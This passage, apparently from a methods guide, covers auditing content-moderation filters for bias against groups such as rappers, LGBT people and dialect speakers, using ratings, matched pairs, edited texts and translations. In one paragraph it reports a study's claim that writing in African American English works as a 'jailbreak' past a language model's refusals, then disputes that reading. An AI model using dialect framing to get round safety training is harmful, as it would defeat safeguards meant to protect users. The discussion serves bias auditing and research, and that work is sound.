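Differences are also harder to detect for small groups. So few of Stranisci and colleagues' sentences mentioned genderfluid or gender-nonconforming people that only one of the training-data filters showed a statistically significant difference for them. Auditors often pool small groups into larger ones such as "non-white", but this can hide effects that run in opposite directions. Hartmann and colleagues found that words for Latino people often scored lower than "white", which suggests that such effects exist. It is safest to keep the specific tags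 in the data and pool them only for the analysis.

### How one audit tagged films and television

Proebsting and colleagues took their film tags from existing lists made by volunteers, mostly Wikipedia categories. For television, they also used tags that IMDb users had attached to episodes, following the procedure of Mahomed and colleagues. A work could have several tags or none. The television column below covers only the shortest of the three sets of synopses.

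| Group | Films | Television episodes | Main sources of the film tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2,417 | 110 | A list of films that pass the Bechdel test |
| Men | 330 | 20 | Films about brothers, kings, princes, and fathers and children; a Reddit list |
| Non-white | 1,000 | 45 | Categories such as African-American films, Mexican films and films set in the Middle East |
| White | 239 | 20 | Films set in or about European countries, minus any tagged non-white |
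| LGBT | 351 | 584 | LGBT-related films |
| Straight | 383 | 332 | American romantic comedies, minus any tagged LGBT |
| Christian | 213 | 338 | Films about Christianity; a list of Christian films |
| Non-Christian | 183 | 115 | Films about Islam, Judaism, Buddhism, Satanism, Voodoo and other religions |
| Disability | 439 | 114 | Films about blindness, amputees, autism, mental disorders and other conditions |

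A film passes the Bechdel test if it has two named women who talk to each other about something other than a man. The researchers chose lists based on criteria like this over counts of actors because they wanted films in which an identity matters, which casting alone does not show. Similarly, Wikipedia's instructions are to include a film in its African-American films category if reliable sources call it an African-American film, not just because it stars or was made by African Americans. Using such lists also takes few resources and is easy for others to check.

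The two sides of each comparison come from different kinds of list, which makes them hard to match. A film can pass the Bechdel test with one short conversation, so the women's group covers a wide range of cinema. The men's group relies heavily on films about kings and princes, which probably include many wars and murders. The straight group consists of romantic comedies, while the LGBT group can include any genre. A drama about a white family in Ohio gets no race tag, but an American war film set in Iraq could count as non-white. The non-Christian group mixes films about Judaism with films about Satanism, many of which are presumably horror films.

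Filters react to violence and sex, so these choices could produce gaps between groups even if identity had no effect. Men and non-Christian religions had some of the highest false positive rates in the audit, perhaps partly because of the tagging. Proebsting and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute the over-flagging solely to identity, because the content of the synopses differs between groups in ways they did not account for. An auditor who reuses their tags could reduce the problem by drawing both groups from the same kind of list, for instance by comparing romantic comedies about gay couples with those about straight couples.

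For some of their texts from outside film and television, the researchers tagged identity by searching for words from long lists of slurs, slang and neutral terms. They checked this method against 445,293 online comments that people had labelled by hand and reported accuracy between 93% and 99.8%. Accuracy overstates how well such a method works when a label is rare. The word lists were 94% accurate for the label "non-white", but only about 5% of the comments had that label, so a program that never applied it would have been about 95% accurate. Anyone tagging works automatically should instead report what share of the tagged works belong to the group, and what share of the group's works the method finds.

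### Age ratings as reference labels

Proebsting and colleagues turned the age ratings of films and television programmes into two reference labels. Under "PG-ok", the acceptable works are films rated G or PG and episodes rated TV-Y, TV-Y7, TV-G or TV-PG. "PG-13-ok" adds films rated PG-13 and episodes rated TV-14. The looser label fits most chatbots, whose terms of use require users to be at least 13.

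The researchers dropped unrated works. They also limited the corpus to films released after 1985 and television released after 1997, because the PG-13 rating dates from July 1984 and the television ratings from January 1997. Fewer works count as acceptable under stricter labels. Of the 183 films in the non-Christian group, 68 were acceptable under PG-13-ok but only 18 under PG-ok, too few to estimate a false positive rate with any precision.

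The ratings apply to whole films, but the filters received only plot synopses from TMDB, Wikipedia and IMDb. The researchers assumed that a synopsis is no worse than the film it describes. A synopsis leaves out most of what happens on screen, and the sites' contributors are unlikely to add anything more graphic. If a film is suitable for a 13-year-old, its synopsis should be too, so a flag on that synopsis counts as a false positive. An R rating doesn't show that a flag was correct, because the film may have been rated R for swearing that never appears in the synopsis. The researchers therefore measured only false positives.

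The assumption is reasonable for explicitness but weaker for density. A film may spread three killings over two hours and show none of them directly, while its synopsis mentions all three in a few hundred words. The text given to the filter therefore contains far more violence per sentence than the raters saw per scene. If films about one group have more eventful plots, a filter will flag their synopses more often at the same rating. Synopses are also written in the plain English of online encyclopedias, so testing a filter on them cannot show how it treats a film's dialogue.

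More seriously, the raters may share the filter's bias, as Sap and colleagues' annotators did with tweets. People also disagree about what ratings should take into account, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, is now reviewing television ratings. On 22 April 2026 it asked for comments on whether programmes rated TV-Y, TV-Y7 or TV-G that contain "gender identity themes" should have different ratings or carry warnings. The notice, as quoted by Radio & Television Business Report, cited parents who objected that such programmes appeared "without providing any disclosure or transparency". The industry runs the ratings voluntarily and the FCC does not directly control them, but it can review whether they are adequate (The Washington Times, 2026). In June, Senator Markey, who wrote the law behind the review, condemned the notice as an attempt to pressure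 the ratings system into singling out transgender and nonbinary people (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

A change like this would alter an audit's results even if no filter changed. Suppose that 100 episodes with transgender characters are rated TV-G and a filter flags 20 of them, a false positive rate of 20%. If raters then move 40 of the episodes to TV-14, including 15 that the filter flagged, only 5 of the remaining 60 are false positives under PG-ok, or about 8%. The filter appears to have improved because the raters moved most of the episodes it flagged to TV-14. Auditors should save each rating with the date they collected it, so that a later audit can use both the old and new ratings.

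### Explicit flags on songs

Songs have no age ratings. The nearest equivalent is the "explicit" mark on streaming services, which descends from the US recording industry's Parental Advisory label. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (Zamacola Sánchez de Lamadrid and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) says that record companies apply that label voluntarily and inconsistently. Spotify says its flag depends on information from rights-holders, and there are no public criteria for it.

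Sticco compared Spotify's flag with the language model's scores for the 1,259 reggaeton songs. The model found some explicit sexual content in 623 of them, and Spotify had flagged 167 of those, or 27%. Spotify had also flagged 47 songs in which the model found no explicit sexual content, probably because rights-holders had marked them for swearing, drugs or violence.

The shortfall is large, but it depends on a broad definition that counted any song scoring above zero as sexually explicit, even if the explicit element was minor. Sticco tuned the scoring instructions on about ten hand-labelled songs and tested them on five more, which is very little evidence that a model can reliably score songs in Caribbean Spanish slang. The 27% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Spotify's flag is wrong, but it is enough to show that an unflagged song may well be explicit.

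To measure false positives, an auditor needs to know which works are acceptable. Someone has to decide to give a film a PG rating, but a song without an explicit flag may not have been checked. Deezer, a French streaming service, distinguishes clean songs from unchecked ones. In its data for the WASABI corpus, a research database of about two million songs, 52,000 tracks are explicit and 663,000 are clean. Another 625,000 have some other status, such as "unknown" or "censored version". An auditor should use only the clean tracks as acceptable works.

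Even then, the labels are uneven across genres. In *Love Me, Love Me, Say (and Write!) that You Love Me*, Fell, Cabrio and colleagues (2019) found that some genres were highly overrepresented among the explicit songs in WASABI. They also built a list of 32 words that distinguished explicit songs from clean ones. About half were specific to rap, including "glock", "thug" and "pimp". Three others, "holla", "homie" and "rapper", are not swear words. A filter that only searched for these 32 words predicted the explicit label about as well as much more complex models. A filter trained on such labels may therefore flag the vocabulary of rap along with the swearing.

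This does not prove that the people who apply the labels are biased against rap. Rap songs may contain more of the content the labels are meant to cover, and the researchers did not compare rap and rock songs with equal amounts of swearing. But if the labels are stricter for rap, an audit that relies on them will understate the burden on rappers.

Hiring an expert to relabel the songs helps only partly. Zamacola Sánchez de Lamadrid and Garrido-Merchán had one expert label 100 Spanish-language songs, because many sexual references in reggaeton are slang or double meanings that no standard dictionary contains. But one expert's labels don't show how often another expert would have disagreed, so two or more people who know the genre should label the same songs independently, and the auditor should publish each person's labels.

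### Challenge records for books

Books rarely have an outside rating. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, used the American Library Association's records of challenges (formal requests to remove or restrict a book) as both the sampling frame and the label. They chose 200 challenged books and 200 books without a recorded challenge, matched on genre and period of publication, to test whether chatbots discuss the two sets differently.

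This works for their question, but challenge records are a bad reference label for an audit of disparate impact. A single complaint in one school district is enough to put a title in the records, even if the book stays on the shelf. More seriously, the objections often concern the group itself. The researchers classified 25% of their challenged books under LGBTQ+ themes and another 20% under race or racism. If an auditor assumed that every challenged book deserves a flag, a filter that rejected every novel with a gay character would be marked correct for many of those rejections.

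The books without challenges are not a neutral comparison either. Yu and colleagues took them from bestseller lists and the literary canon, and argue that the matching holds reading level, complexity and cultural prominence constant, but matching on genre and period alone cannot guarantee that. A picture book about two fathers and a classic children's story may share a genre and still differ in length, fame and readership. For books, an auditor will usually have to collect new judgements, for instance from librarians who work with readers of a stated age.

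### What songs, books and films offer

No single medium is best for every audit.

| | Songs | Books | Films and television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A few hundred words | Up to 100,000 words or more | A few sentences for a short synopsis, thousands of words for a script |
| Outside label | Explicit flag, often missing | No standard rating | Age rating |
| Group information | Performer usually clear, songwriter less so | Author usually clear | Many creators, but detailed subject lists |
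| Available text | Lyrics sites, with errors | E-books, or free text of older works | Synopses are easy to get, scripts harder |
| Sharing the text | Usually restricted | Restricted unless out of copyright | Wikipedia synopses are reusable, scripts usually are not |

Songs are the easiest works to collect in large numbers. The 3,911 songs in Werner's rap corpus average about 540 words, short enough for most filters to process whole. They are not fully independent, because Lil' Wayne alone accounts for 643 of them. Books offer long passages by a known author, but each takes more work to obtain and process. Films have the best labels but the worst text, because many audits have to use summaries written by someone else. Descriptions of the data can make it unclear whether an audit used summaries. Penn Today wrote that Mahomed and colleagues had tested actual television scripts, but Proebsting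 and colleagues, three of whom worked on both studies, describe the texts as episode synopses.

Lyrics also need cleaning. Sticco took them from the website Genius and found that some were missing and others had notes or page text mixed in. A program caught the missing ones, and Sticco checked doubtful cases by hand against three other lyrics sites. Without this cleaning, a filter might flag a fan's comment instead of the lyric. One transcriber may also write "going to" where another writes "gonna", so lyrics used to compare language varieties should all come from the same source or, better, from the artists' own published versions.

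### Publishing a corpus that others can rebuild

Copyright prevents most auditors from posting their texts online. They can use only works whose licences allow sharing, but that can drastically reduce the number of works to choose from. *IncompeBench* (2026), a test of music search, uses the work of a single composer, Kevin MacLeod, because it was the only suitable collection found of varied, high-quality music that could be shared freely. One composer was enough for that test, but an audit that compares groups of artists needs many. Books published before 1931 can also be shared in the United States, where they are out of copyright, but American publishers of that era put out far fewer books by Black authors than by white ones, and the language of both has dated.

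Projects that use copyrighted lyrics differ in how much they release. *Tarab* (2026), a collection of Arabic lyrics and poetry, includes the text itself, states that it is for research and gives rights-holders a procedure for requesting removal. This arrangement is the most useful for other researchers and the riskiest for the publisher. *SLEEPING-DISCO 9M* (2025) publishes only song information and links, and shares the lyrics privately with researchers after verifying their purpose. Its licence forbids derivative versions, so an auditor could not publish a copy with group tags added. *SongSage* (2026) released its language model for music but withheld nearly all of its data on copyright grounds.

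*The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026) is closer to what an audit needs. It provides toxicity labels for 2,396 segments of 397 songs, along with identifiers, artists, durations and a link to each song on YouTube. Another team can therefore find the same songs, although the release contains no lyrics or recordings. It also leaves out the code and the individual annotators' ratings, so outsiders cannot check how often the annotators agreed.

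Links and identifiers may not be enough to recover the exact text. *Semantic Communities and Boundary-Spanning Lyrics in K-pop* (2026) specifies the version of a public lyrics collection associated with its data. But its corpus of 7,891 songs differs from that collection, and nobody has independently verified how the corpus was derived from it, so a reader who downloads the collection cannot be sure of obtaining the same corpus.

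An auditor can publish a table with one row per work. Each row should include a standard identifier (an ISRC code for a recording, an ISBN for an edition of a book, an IMDb number for a film), where the text came from and when it was collected. It should also include the group the work is associated with, the reason for that association and the evidence for it, such as an interview in which the author discusses her background. The reference label needs its own source and date. For excerpts, the row should also show where the passage begins and ends in the work.

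The row should also include a checksum, a short code computed from the cleaned text that changes if a single character changes. If another team's checksum matches, that team has the same text. If the checksums differ, a word count will help show whether the difference is a stray comma or a missing verse. The auditor should also publish the cleaning code and a list of the works excluded at each stage, with reasons.

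The saved filter outputs belong in the same table. Sticco released the collection code, the scoring instructions and the corpus, but warned that OpenAI can change the model behind the name "gpt-5.1", so rerunning the instructions may give different scores.

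## Constructing matched pairs

Once the corpus is in a table, the auditor can start pairing texts. A matched pair can be two existing works, an original and an edited copy, one text under two labels, or two versions of the same work. The type of pair affects how confidently the auditor can identify the cause of a gap, and whether the result applies to works that real people wrote.

### Two real works with similar features

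To pair existing works, the auditor measures features that might affect flagging, such as length and swearing, then looks for works from each group with similar values. Choosing the features is a separate problem, because matching on some of them would erase part of the disparity. The simplest method, exact matching, requires the two works to have identical values on every feature. It suits features with few possible values, such as an age rating, but two songs rarely have the same number of words and the same number of swear words.

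Coarsened exact matching avoids this problem by sorting the values of each feature into bins. Two songs match if they fall into the same bin on every feature. Suppose an auditor has these eleven invented songs by songwriters from two groups, A and B, and human raters have scored the violence in each lyric from 0 to 5.

| Song | Group | Year | Words | Swear words | Violence | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
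| Corner Light | A | 1998 | 420 | 6 | 3 | Harbour Road |
| Porch Song | A | 2004 | 310 | 0 | 0 | Kitchen Radio |
| Night Shift | A | 2011 | 505 | 2 | 1 | Overtime |
| Red Clay | A | 2016 | 460 | 9 | 2 | Dust |
| Roll Call | A | 2019 | 780 | 31 | 5 | None |
| Harbour Road | B | 1997 | 400 | 5 | 3 | Corner Light |
| Kitchen Radio | B | 2005 | 330 | 0 | 0 | Porch Song |
| Overtime | B | 2012 | 480 | 3 | 1 | Night Shift |
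| Dust | B | 2014 | 470 | 8 | 2 | Red Clay |
| Summer Lawn | B | 2018 | 290 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Silver Car | B | 2010 | 350 | 1 | 0 | None |

The auditor bins the works by decade, length (under 400 words, 400 to 549, or 550 and over) and number of swear words (none, 1 to 9, or 10 and over). Violence ratings must be equal. "Corner Light" and "Harbour Road" match because both are songs from the 1990s with 400 to 549 words, 1 to 9 swear words and a violence rating of 3. The same rules give three more pairs. "Roll Call" has no partner because no song in group B has a violence rating of 5.

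The next step is to check whether the matched groups are in fact alike. Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, explains that conclusions from matched samples are valid only if the measured features have similar distributions in both groups. The usual check is the standardised mean difference, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread:

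d = (mean of A − mean of B) ÷ √((variance of A + variance of B) ÷ 2)

Before matching, group A averages 9.6 swear words and group B 2.8. The variances are 155.3 and 10.2, so d has a denominator of 9.1 and equals 0.74. The table uses the same denominator after matching, so that d can fall only if the averages move closer together.

| Feature | A, all | B, all | d before | A, matched | B, matched | d after |
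|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2009.6 | 2009.3 | 0.03 | 2007.3 | 2007.0 | 0.03 |
| Words | 495 | 387 | 0.80 | 424 | 420 | 0.03 |
| Swear words | 9.6 | 2.8 | 0.74 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 0.03 |
| Violence | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.00 |

Some researchers treat any d above 0.10 as a meaningful imbalance, while others allow 0.25, according to *Early Parenting Program as Intervention Strategy for Emotional Distress in First-Time Mothers*, a medical study that used matching. That study also compares the variances, since two groups can have the same average but very different extremes. Here the ratio of the variances for swear words falls from 15.3 to 1.4, where 1 is ideal.

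Matching achieves this good balance by excluding songs that have no counterpart in the other group. Suppose the filter flags "Roll Call" and "Red Clay" and passes the other nine songs. Over the whole corpus, it has flagged two of group A's five songs (40%) and none of group B's six. Among the matched songs, it has flagged one of group A's four (25%) and none of group B's four. Both results are correct, but the second covers only the matched songs, which are milder than group A's songs as a whole. An audit that reported only the matched result would leave out the group A song that a filter is most likely to block.

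This problem is common with text. Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2018), in *Matching with Text Data*, point out that one group often has types of document that the other lacks. The best remedy is to search for more songs by group B until one resembles "Roll Call". Widening the bins would be quicker, but it might pair "Roll Call" with "Dust", which has 23 fewer swear words and a much lower violence rating. If the filter then flagged only "Roll Call", the difference in content could easily be the reason.

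### Bins, propensity scores and embeddings

Even sensible bins leave some differences between matched works. A song with one swear word and a song with nine fall into the same bin, and if group A's songs tend to sit near the top of each bin, the filter may flag them more often for that reason alone. *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching* (Wan, 2026) shows that this leftover difference does not disappear as the sample grows. An auditor can correct for it after matching with a regression on the unbinned values, but only if the regression has the right form.

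Narrower bins reduce the remaining differences between paired works but leave more works without a match. By default, the R package MatchIt creates 10 bins per feature for a sample of 300. With four features, that makes 10,000 combinations, so most of 300 songs would probably have no match.

A propensity score reduces all of a work's features to one number. In medicine, it is the probability that a patient with certain characteristics receives a treatment. In an audit, it is the probability that a work with certain features belongs to group A. The auditor estimates it with a logistic regression of group membership on the features, then pairs works with similar scores. Even the closest available match may have a very different score, so the auditor sets a caliper, the largest difference allowed within a pair. *An Introductory Tutorial on Propensity Score Matching in RStudio* gives a commonly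 recommended caliper of 0.2 standard deviations of the score's logit (the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p) for a score p).

Two works with the same propensity score need not be alike. A short, violent song and a long one full of swearing may be equally likely to come from group A. Across many pairs, such differences should cancel out if the regression used to estimate the scores is right. But King and Nielsen argued in 2019 that discarding the worst propensity matches can make the remaining groups less alike. Wan replies that the differences they measured arise by chance and cause no bias. Wan also finds that, after adjustment, propensity matching and coarsened matching can perform similarly with few features, but that coarsened matching breaks down with many.

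For an audit, coarsened matching on a few important features is a better starting point than propensity scores. People will want to read the pairs in which the filter flagged one work and passed the other, and two songs with nothing in common except a propensity score will not convince them. Propensity scores are useful when the corpus is large and the list of features is long.

These methods can account for what a text is about only if somebody has measured it. An embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, can help because texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor computes the distance between the embeddings of every work in one group and every work in the other, pairs the closest works, and rejects pairs whose distance exceeds a set limit, called a caliper.

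Mozer and colleagues treat any method for matching texts as a combination of a way to turn text into numbers and a way to measure distance. They had people judge the matches from more than 100 combinations and found a trade-off between the number of matches and their quality, although many methods did poorly on both. They recommend human checks when matching on subtle qualities of a text. An auditor could ask readers to rate how similar each pair is without telling them which group each work comes from or what the filter decided.

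Embeddings can also place two songs about pickup trucks close together even though one ends in a murder. Dialect affects embeddings too, so the closest cross-group pairs may be those with the least African American English, and the audit would then miss the effect of dialect on the filter. One solution is to require equal violence ratings first and use embeddings only to choose among the remaining candidates. The auditor should not match on another classifier's toxicity score, because if the two systems share a bias, matching on the score will hide it.

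Even careful matching leaves unmeasured differences between real works. "Red Clay" might tell its story from the killer's point of view and "Dust" from a witness's. If the filter flags only "Red Clay", a balance table won't show why. But because both texts are exactly as published, the gap in flagging is one that real writers face.

### One work with a single attribute edited

Creating both versions of a pair from a single text removes unmeasured differences between them. The auditor changes one attribute, such as a character's name or religion, runs both versions through the filter and compares the results. The sentence templates used by Dixon and colleagues are the simplest form of this design.

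In *Watching the Watchers*, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024) tested four commercial moderation services by swapping minority and majority terms in the same sentence. They drew up 34 neutral pairs of terms, with several words per group because a service might treat "woman" differently from "female". This produced 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs from MegaSpeech, a collection of short texts diversified with generative AI. For each pair, they subtracted one toxicity score from the other. If a sentence scored 0.31 with "gay" and 0.18 with "straight", for instance, the word would account for the 0.13 difference.

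That interpretation assumes that the two terms are equally neutral and that neither interacts with the rest of the sentence in a way the other doesn't, for example by turning it into a stereotype. Template sentences satisfy the second assumption almost by design, but other sentences often don't. Hartmann and colleagues found more variation between groups in the MegaSpeech sentences than in the templates, which they attribute to the richer context.

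The differences were also larger in harmless sentences than in toxic ones. A sentence that already scores 0.95 has little room to rise, so milder passages are better test material than a novel's most violent chapter, where edits may show no effect even if the filter is biased.

Longer works are harder to edit because a character's identity affects more of the text than the words that name it. In a short story where Daniel visits his wife Helen in hospital, an auditor could quickly make the couple two men by changing "Helen" to "Henry", "wife" to "husband" and "she" to "he". But if the story is set in Ohio in 1955, Henry cannot be Daniel's husband, and a nurse who greets the couple without surprise no longer fits the period. If Helen is in hospital to give birth, the plot no longer makes sense. Similarly, replacing "church" with "mosque" throughout a novel introduces errors if the characters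 sing in the choir every Sunday, because mosques generally have no choirs and hold their main weekly prayer on Friday.

A filter may score an edited passage differently because the editing is awkward, and the auditor would mistake that effect for an effect of mentioning gay men or Muslims. The auditor can test for this by showing each reader one version and asking whether anyone has altered the text. If readers suspect the edited versions more often than the originals, the edits need more work. It also helps to edit in both directions, turning some gay couples into straight ones, so that both sides of the comparison include edited copies.

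Small edits can also change scores for reasons unrelated to identity. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which changing a sentence from active to passive voice, or reordering its words, significantly changed its Perspective API score. An audit therefore needs placebo edits that keep the group association the same, such as changing "Helen" to "Alice". If the placebo edits change the scores as much as the identity edits do, the filter is reacting to wording in general. Using several names for each group also helps, since a single name also hints at age, class and region.

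### One text under different attributions

An auditor can keep the text the same and change what readers believe about its source. Carrie Fried used this design in 1996 and 1999 to study the public outcry over violent rap songs. Participants read a violent passage labeled as either rap or country. The passage came from "Bad Man's Blunder", a 1960 recording by the folk group the Kingston Trio, in which the narrator shoots a deputy. In the 1999 experiment, participants who thought the passage was rap judged it more harshly on every question.

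Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich (2016), in *The Threatening Nature of “Rap” Music*, repeated the experiment online to see whether the effect had outlasted the controversies of the 1990s. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with each of 14 statements, such as that the lyrics were threatening or that the song needed a warning label. The table gives the average rating, and higher numbers mean a more negative reaction.

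| Experiment | Lyric | People | Rap label | Country label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad Man's Blunder | 126 | 4.1 | 3.5 | Not tested |
| 2 | A Boy Named Sue | 231 | 4.7 | 4.2 | Not tested |
| 3 | Bad Man's Blunder | 314 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The differences amount to about a third of a standard deviation in each experiment. No single result is overwhelming (the p-values range from 0.015 to 0.043), but all three are in the same direction as Fried's. However, the rap label made people rate the song as significantly more offensive only in the third experiment, and more literally true only in the first two. Most participants were white, and all had volunteered for paid online work.

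The third experiment added a group of people who saw no label. They reacted much like those who saw the country label, so the effect comes from a penalty for rap rather than a bonus for country. Dunbar and colleagues also told some participants that the songwriter was Black and others that the songwriter was white, and this made no detectable difference. Only about 157 people were told each race, so the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than that of the genre label.

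The design works only if readers believe the label. Before the second experiment, the researchers asked 35 other people to guess the genre of the passage from "A Boy Named Sue", a Johnny Cash song. Twelve said country, seven said rap, seven said rock and nine named something else, so either label was believable.

In *Character judgements of rap music fans*, Putter, Miller and colleagues (2026) used a less ambiguous text. They showed 504 people an obscene and violent lyric by a defendant in a murder trial and described it as an 18-year-old's favourite song. They labelled it rap, metal, electronic dance music or pop, or gave it no label. The label had no significant effect on how capable of murder or how sexually aggressive people thought the fan was. When asked for the song's genre, 81% of participants said rap. Among those who had been told it was pop, 90% said rap and 4% said pop. Since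 so few people accepted the false labels, the result is weak evidence on whether labels matter. Participants also judged a fan instead of a lyric, so the result does not contradict the earlier experiments.

To test a filter this way, the auditor puts a short header with a title, an artist and a genre above the lyric. A filter can only respond to this information if it receives it, as a guard model often does, for example when a user pastes a lyric with its title and asks what it means. Each lyric should go through the filter four times: without a header, with a header that gives no hint of the group, and with a header for each of the two groups. Comparing the first two results shows whether the filter reacts to the presence of a header. The title should be the same in every header, because the filter may react to its words.

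A famous artist's name brings the artist's reputation with it, while an invented name may suggest no group at all. The best compromise is probably to use several invented names per group and test them on human readers first. The lyric also needs testing, which the auditor can do by asking the guard model for the lyric's genre in a separate query. If the model classifies it as rap whatever the genre in the header, the lyric is unsuitable, as Putter's was. A lyric that the model recognises is also unsuitable, because the model can identify the header as false.

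Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, apply the design on a large scale. Four language models rated their agreement with 4,800 short statements on social and political topics. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, including no source, "a person", and a person from France, China or the United States, for 192,000 ratings in all. Agreement fell when the source was "a person from China". It fell most in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, by about 6 percentage points overall and 24 on international relations, where OpenAI's o3-mini dropped by less than 3 points.

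In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, so it had treated the source as information about whether the statement made sense.

A filter might also use an artist's name to interpret a line, and sometimes it should. If the policy permits reclaimed slurs, for example, the same word can be acceptable from one singer but not from another. The auditor should therefore choose lyrics for which the singer's identity doesn't matter under the policy, such as a story about a robbery. If the filter flags those lyrics under one name but not under another, the policy doesn't justify the difference.

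### Translations and other parallel versions

Some works already exist in two versions, and an auditor can have others made. Translations let the auditor compare languages. Nogara and colleagues used translations to investigate why Perspective API gave German text such high toxicity scores. They collected about 1.2 million German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and machine-translated them into English. The median score was 0.132 for the German originals and 0.012 for the translations.

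The translation software may have softened the language, for instance by skipping slang. The researchers tested this on samples of 10,000 tweets. German tweets typically scored 0.085 higher than their English translations, while Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation. The researchers then translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and the German versions again scored higher. Softening cannot explain that result, because both versions were machine translations.

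At Perspective's recommended threshold of 0.7, a platform would have removed ten times more of the tweets in German than in English. Across all the thresholds the researchers tried, the median increase in removals was about 430%. An audit that reported only the median scores would have made the problem look minor, since both medians are far below any threshold a platform would use.

The likely cause is a technical fault. Scores in other languages formed a smooth curve, but more than 10% of the German scores fell on a handful of exact values. The researchers found no words or characters that explained this. German summaries from Wikipedia had the same spikes and scored higher than English summaries of the same pages, so the problem was not limited to angry tweets. These scores date from 2022 and 2023, and other filters may handle German well. The method would also work for a novel and its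 published translation. A literary translator may soften or sharpen a scene on purpose, so scoring a second translation helps to show how much the score depends on that choice.

Cover versions are of limited use for testing a filter that reads only text, because it will treat two singers' recordings of the same words identically. If the auditor adds the singers' names, the pair can test whether attribution changes the filter's decision, using real names and lyrics that both artists recorded. Singers sometimes change pronouns or drop a swear word, so the auditor has to compare the two lyrics line by line.

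Clean and explicit edits of a song differ in swearing rather than group association, so they aren't a matched pair by themselves, but they can help explain a gap. Suppose a filter flags 40% of explicit rap songs and 25% of explicit rock songs. If it flags 5% of the clean edits in both genres, swearing or the way the filter treats it explains most of the gap. If it flags 20% of the clean rap songs and 5% of the clean rock songs, the filter is reacting to something else, perhaps to words such as "glock" that a clean edit may leave in. Auditors who look for songs in the WASABI corpus should check where each label came from, because Fell and colleagues used a classifier to label 455,000 English tracks that had no label. In testing, the classifier's F-score, which reflects both missed explicit songs and false alarms, was only 77.3%.

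### Dialect rewrites and stated identity

A dialect rewrite expresses the same content in another variety of English. It can show whether a filter responds to how people write, separately from what they say about themselves. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tried to separate these two effects. They asked two open models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, to complete 2,219 sentence fragments from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In three conditions, the user wrote in standard English and claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. In the other three, the user gave no biography and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or standard English.

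Qwen never refused, so the refusal results come from Gemma alone. Stating that the user was Black raised the estimated probability of refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating that he was white. Refusals were far less common without a biography, and Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect works as a "jailbreak" that gets users past the model's safety training.

Their own counts suggest a simpler explanation, that the drop came mainly from the missing biography. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals cited a policy or declined outright. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt, which is a fairly natural reply to half a sentence. The Black biography drew 630 of these evasions, and the white and Singaporean biographies drew 848 between them. Without a biography, African American English drew 116, slightly more than the 95 for standard English, and Singapore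 English drew 16.

No condition combined a biography with a dialect, so the study cannot show how the two interact. An audit should test both standard English and dialect, each with and without a stated identity. Comparing the two standard English versions gives the effect of stating an identity, and comparing the two versions without a stated identity gives the effect of dialect. The version with both dialect and a stated identity shows whether the two effects add up or one changes the effect of the other.

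The rewriting needs care. Haq and Saldías drafted their prompts with help from a language model and checked them against linguistic descriptions to control the wording, but their African American English prompt began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", which reads like a caricature. They acknowledge that the prompts show how a model responds to dialect signals rather than to native speakers' writing.

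For lyrics or dialogue, native speakers should write the versions, and other native speakers should check them for naturalness and changes in meaning. Some changes are hard to avoid. For example, African American English can mark a habitual action with "be", as in "he be working", and a standard version needs an extra word such as "usually" to mean the same thing. Starting half of the pairs from dialect originals and half from standard ones keeps the dialect text from always being the rewrite.

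### Combining edited and real pairs

An auditor can isolate the effect of a single cue by editing a text or changing its label. If a filter flags a scene with two husbands but passes the same scene with a husband and wife, the auditor knows what triggered the flag, at least when the edit is plausible and placebo edits have no such effect. But the edited scene does not come from a published work, and the result does not show how often the filter flags real novels about gay couples. Pairs of real works show this, but with less certainty about the cause.

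If possible, an auditor should compare matched works and also test edited passages from the same works. Suppose a filter flags 12% of acceptable novels about gay couples and 4% of the novels matched with them. The auditor then takes passages from the novels about gay couples and changes one partner's gender in each couple. If the filter flags the edited passages much less often, it is probably reacting to the gay characters. If the edits make no difference, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in how frankly the novels describe sex or in a feature that the matching missed. The filter would still flag the novels about gay couples three times as often, but retraining it on identity words would not help their writers.

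The opposite result is also possible. Changing the couple's genders might raise the scores by 0.05 in nearly every passage, while the filter flags real novels in the two groups equally often because few of them score near the threshold. The operator should still take this result seriously, because the same bias would affect novelists at a lower threshold.

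## Controlling for vocabulary frequency and other confounds

Suppose a filter flags 32% of one group's songs and 11% of another's, and the first group's lyrics contain more swearing. An auditor who ignores the swearing may blame the filter for a difference between the songs, but controlling for it may hide part of the disparity. Whether to control for swearing depends on what the filter's policy forbids and which disparity the auditor wants to measure.

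### Two senses of vocabulary frequency

"Vocabulary frequency" can mean either how often a text uses words that the filter reacts to or how common the text's words are in English as a whole, and so probably in the filter's training data. These two measures don't always match. Swear words raise many filters' scores but are very common. The Jamaican word "siddung" (sit down) is harmless but rare in most written English.

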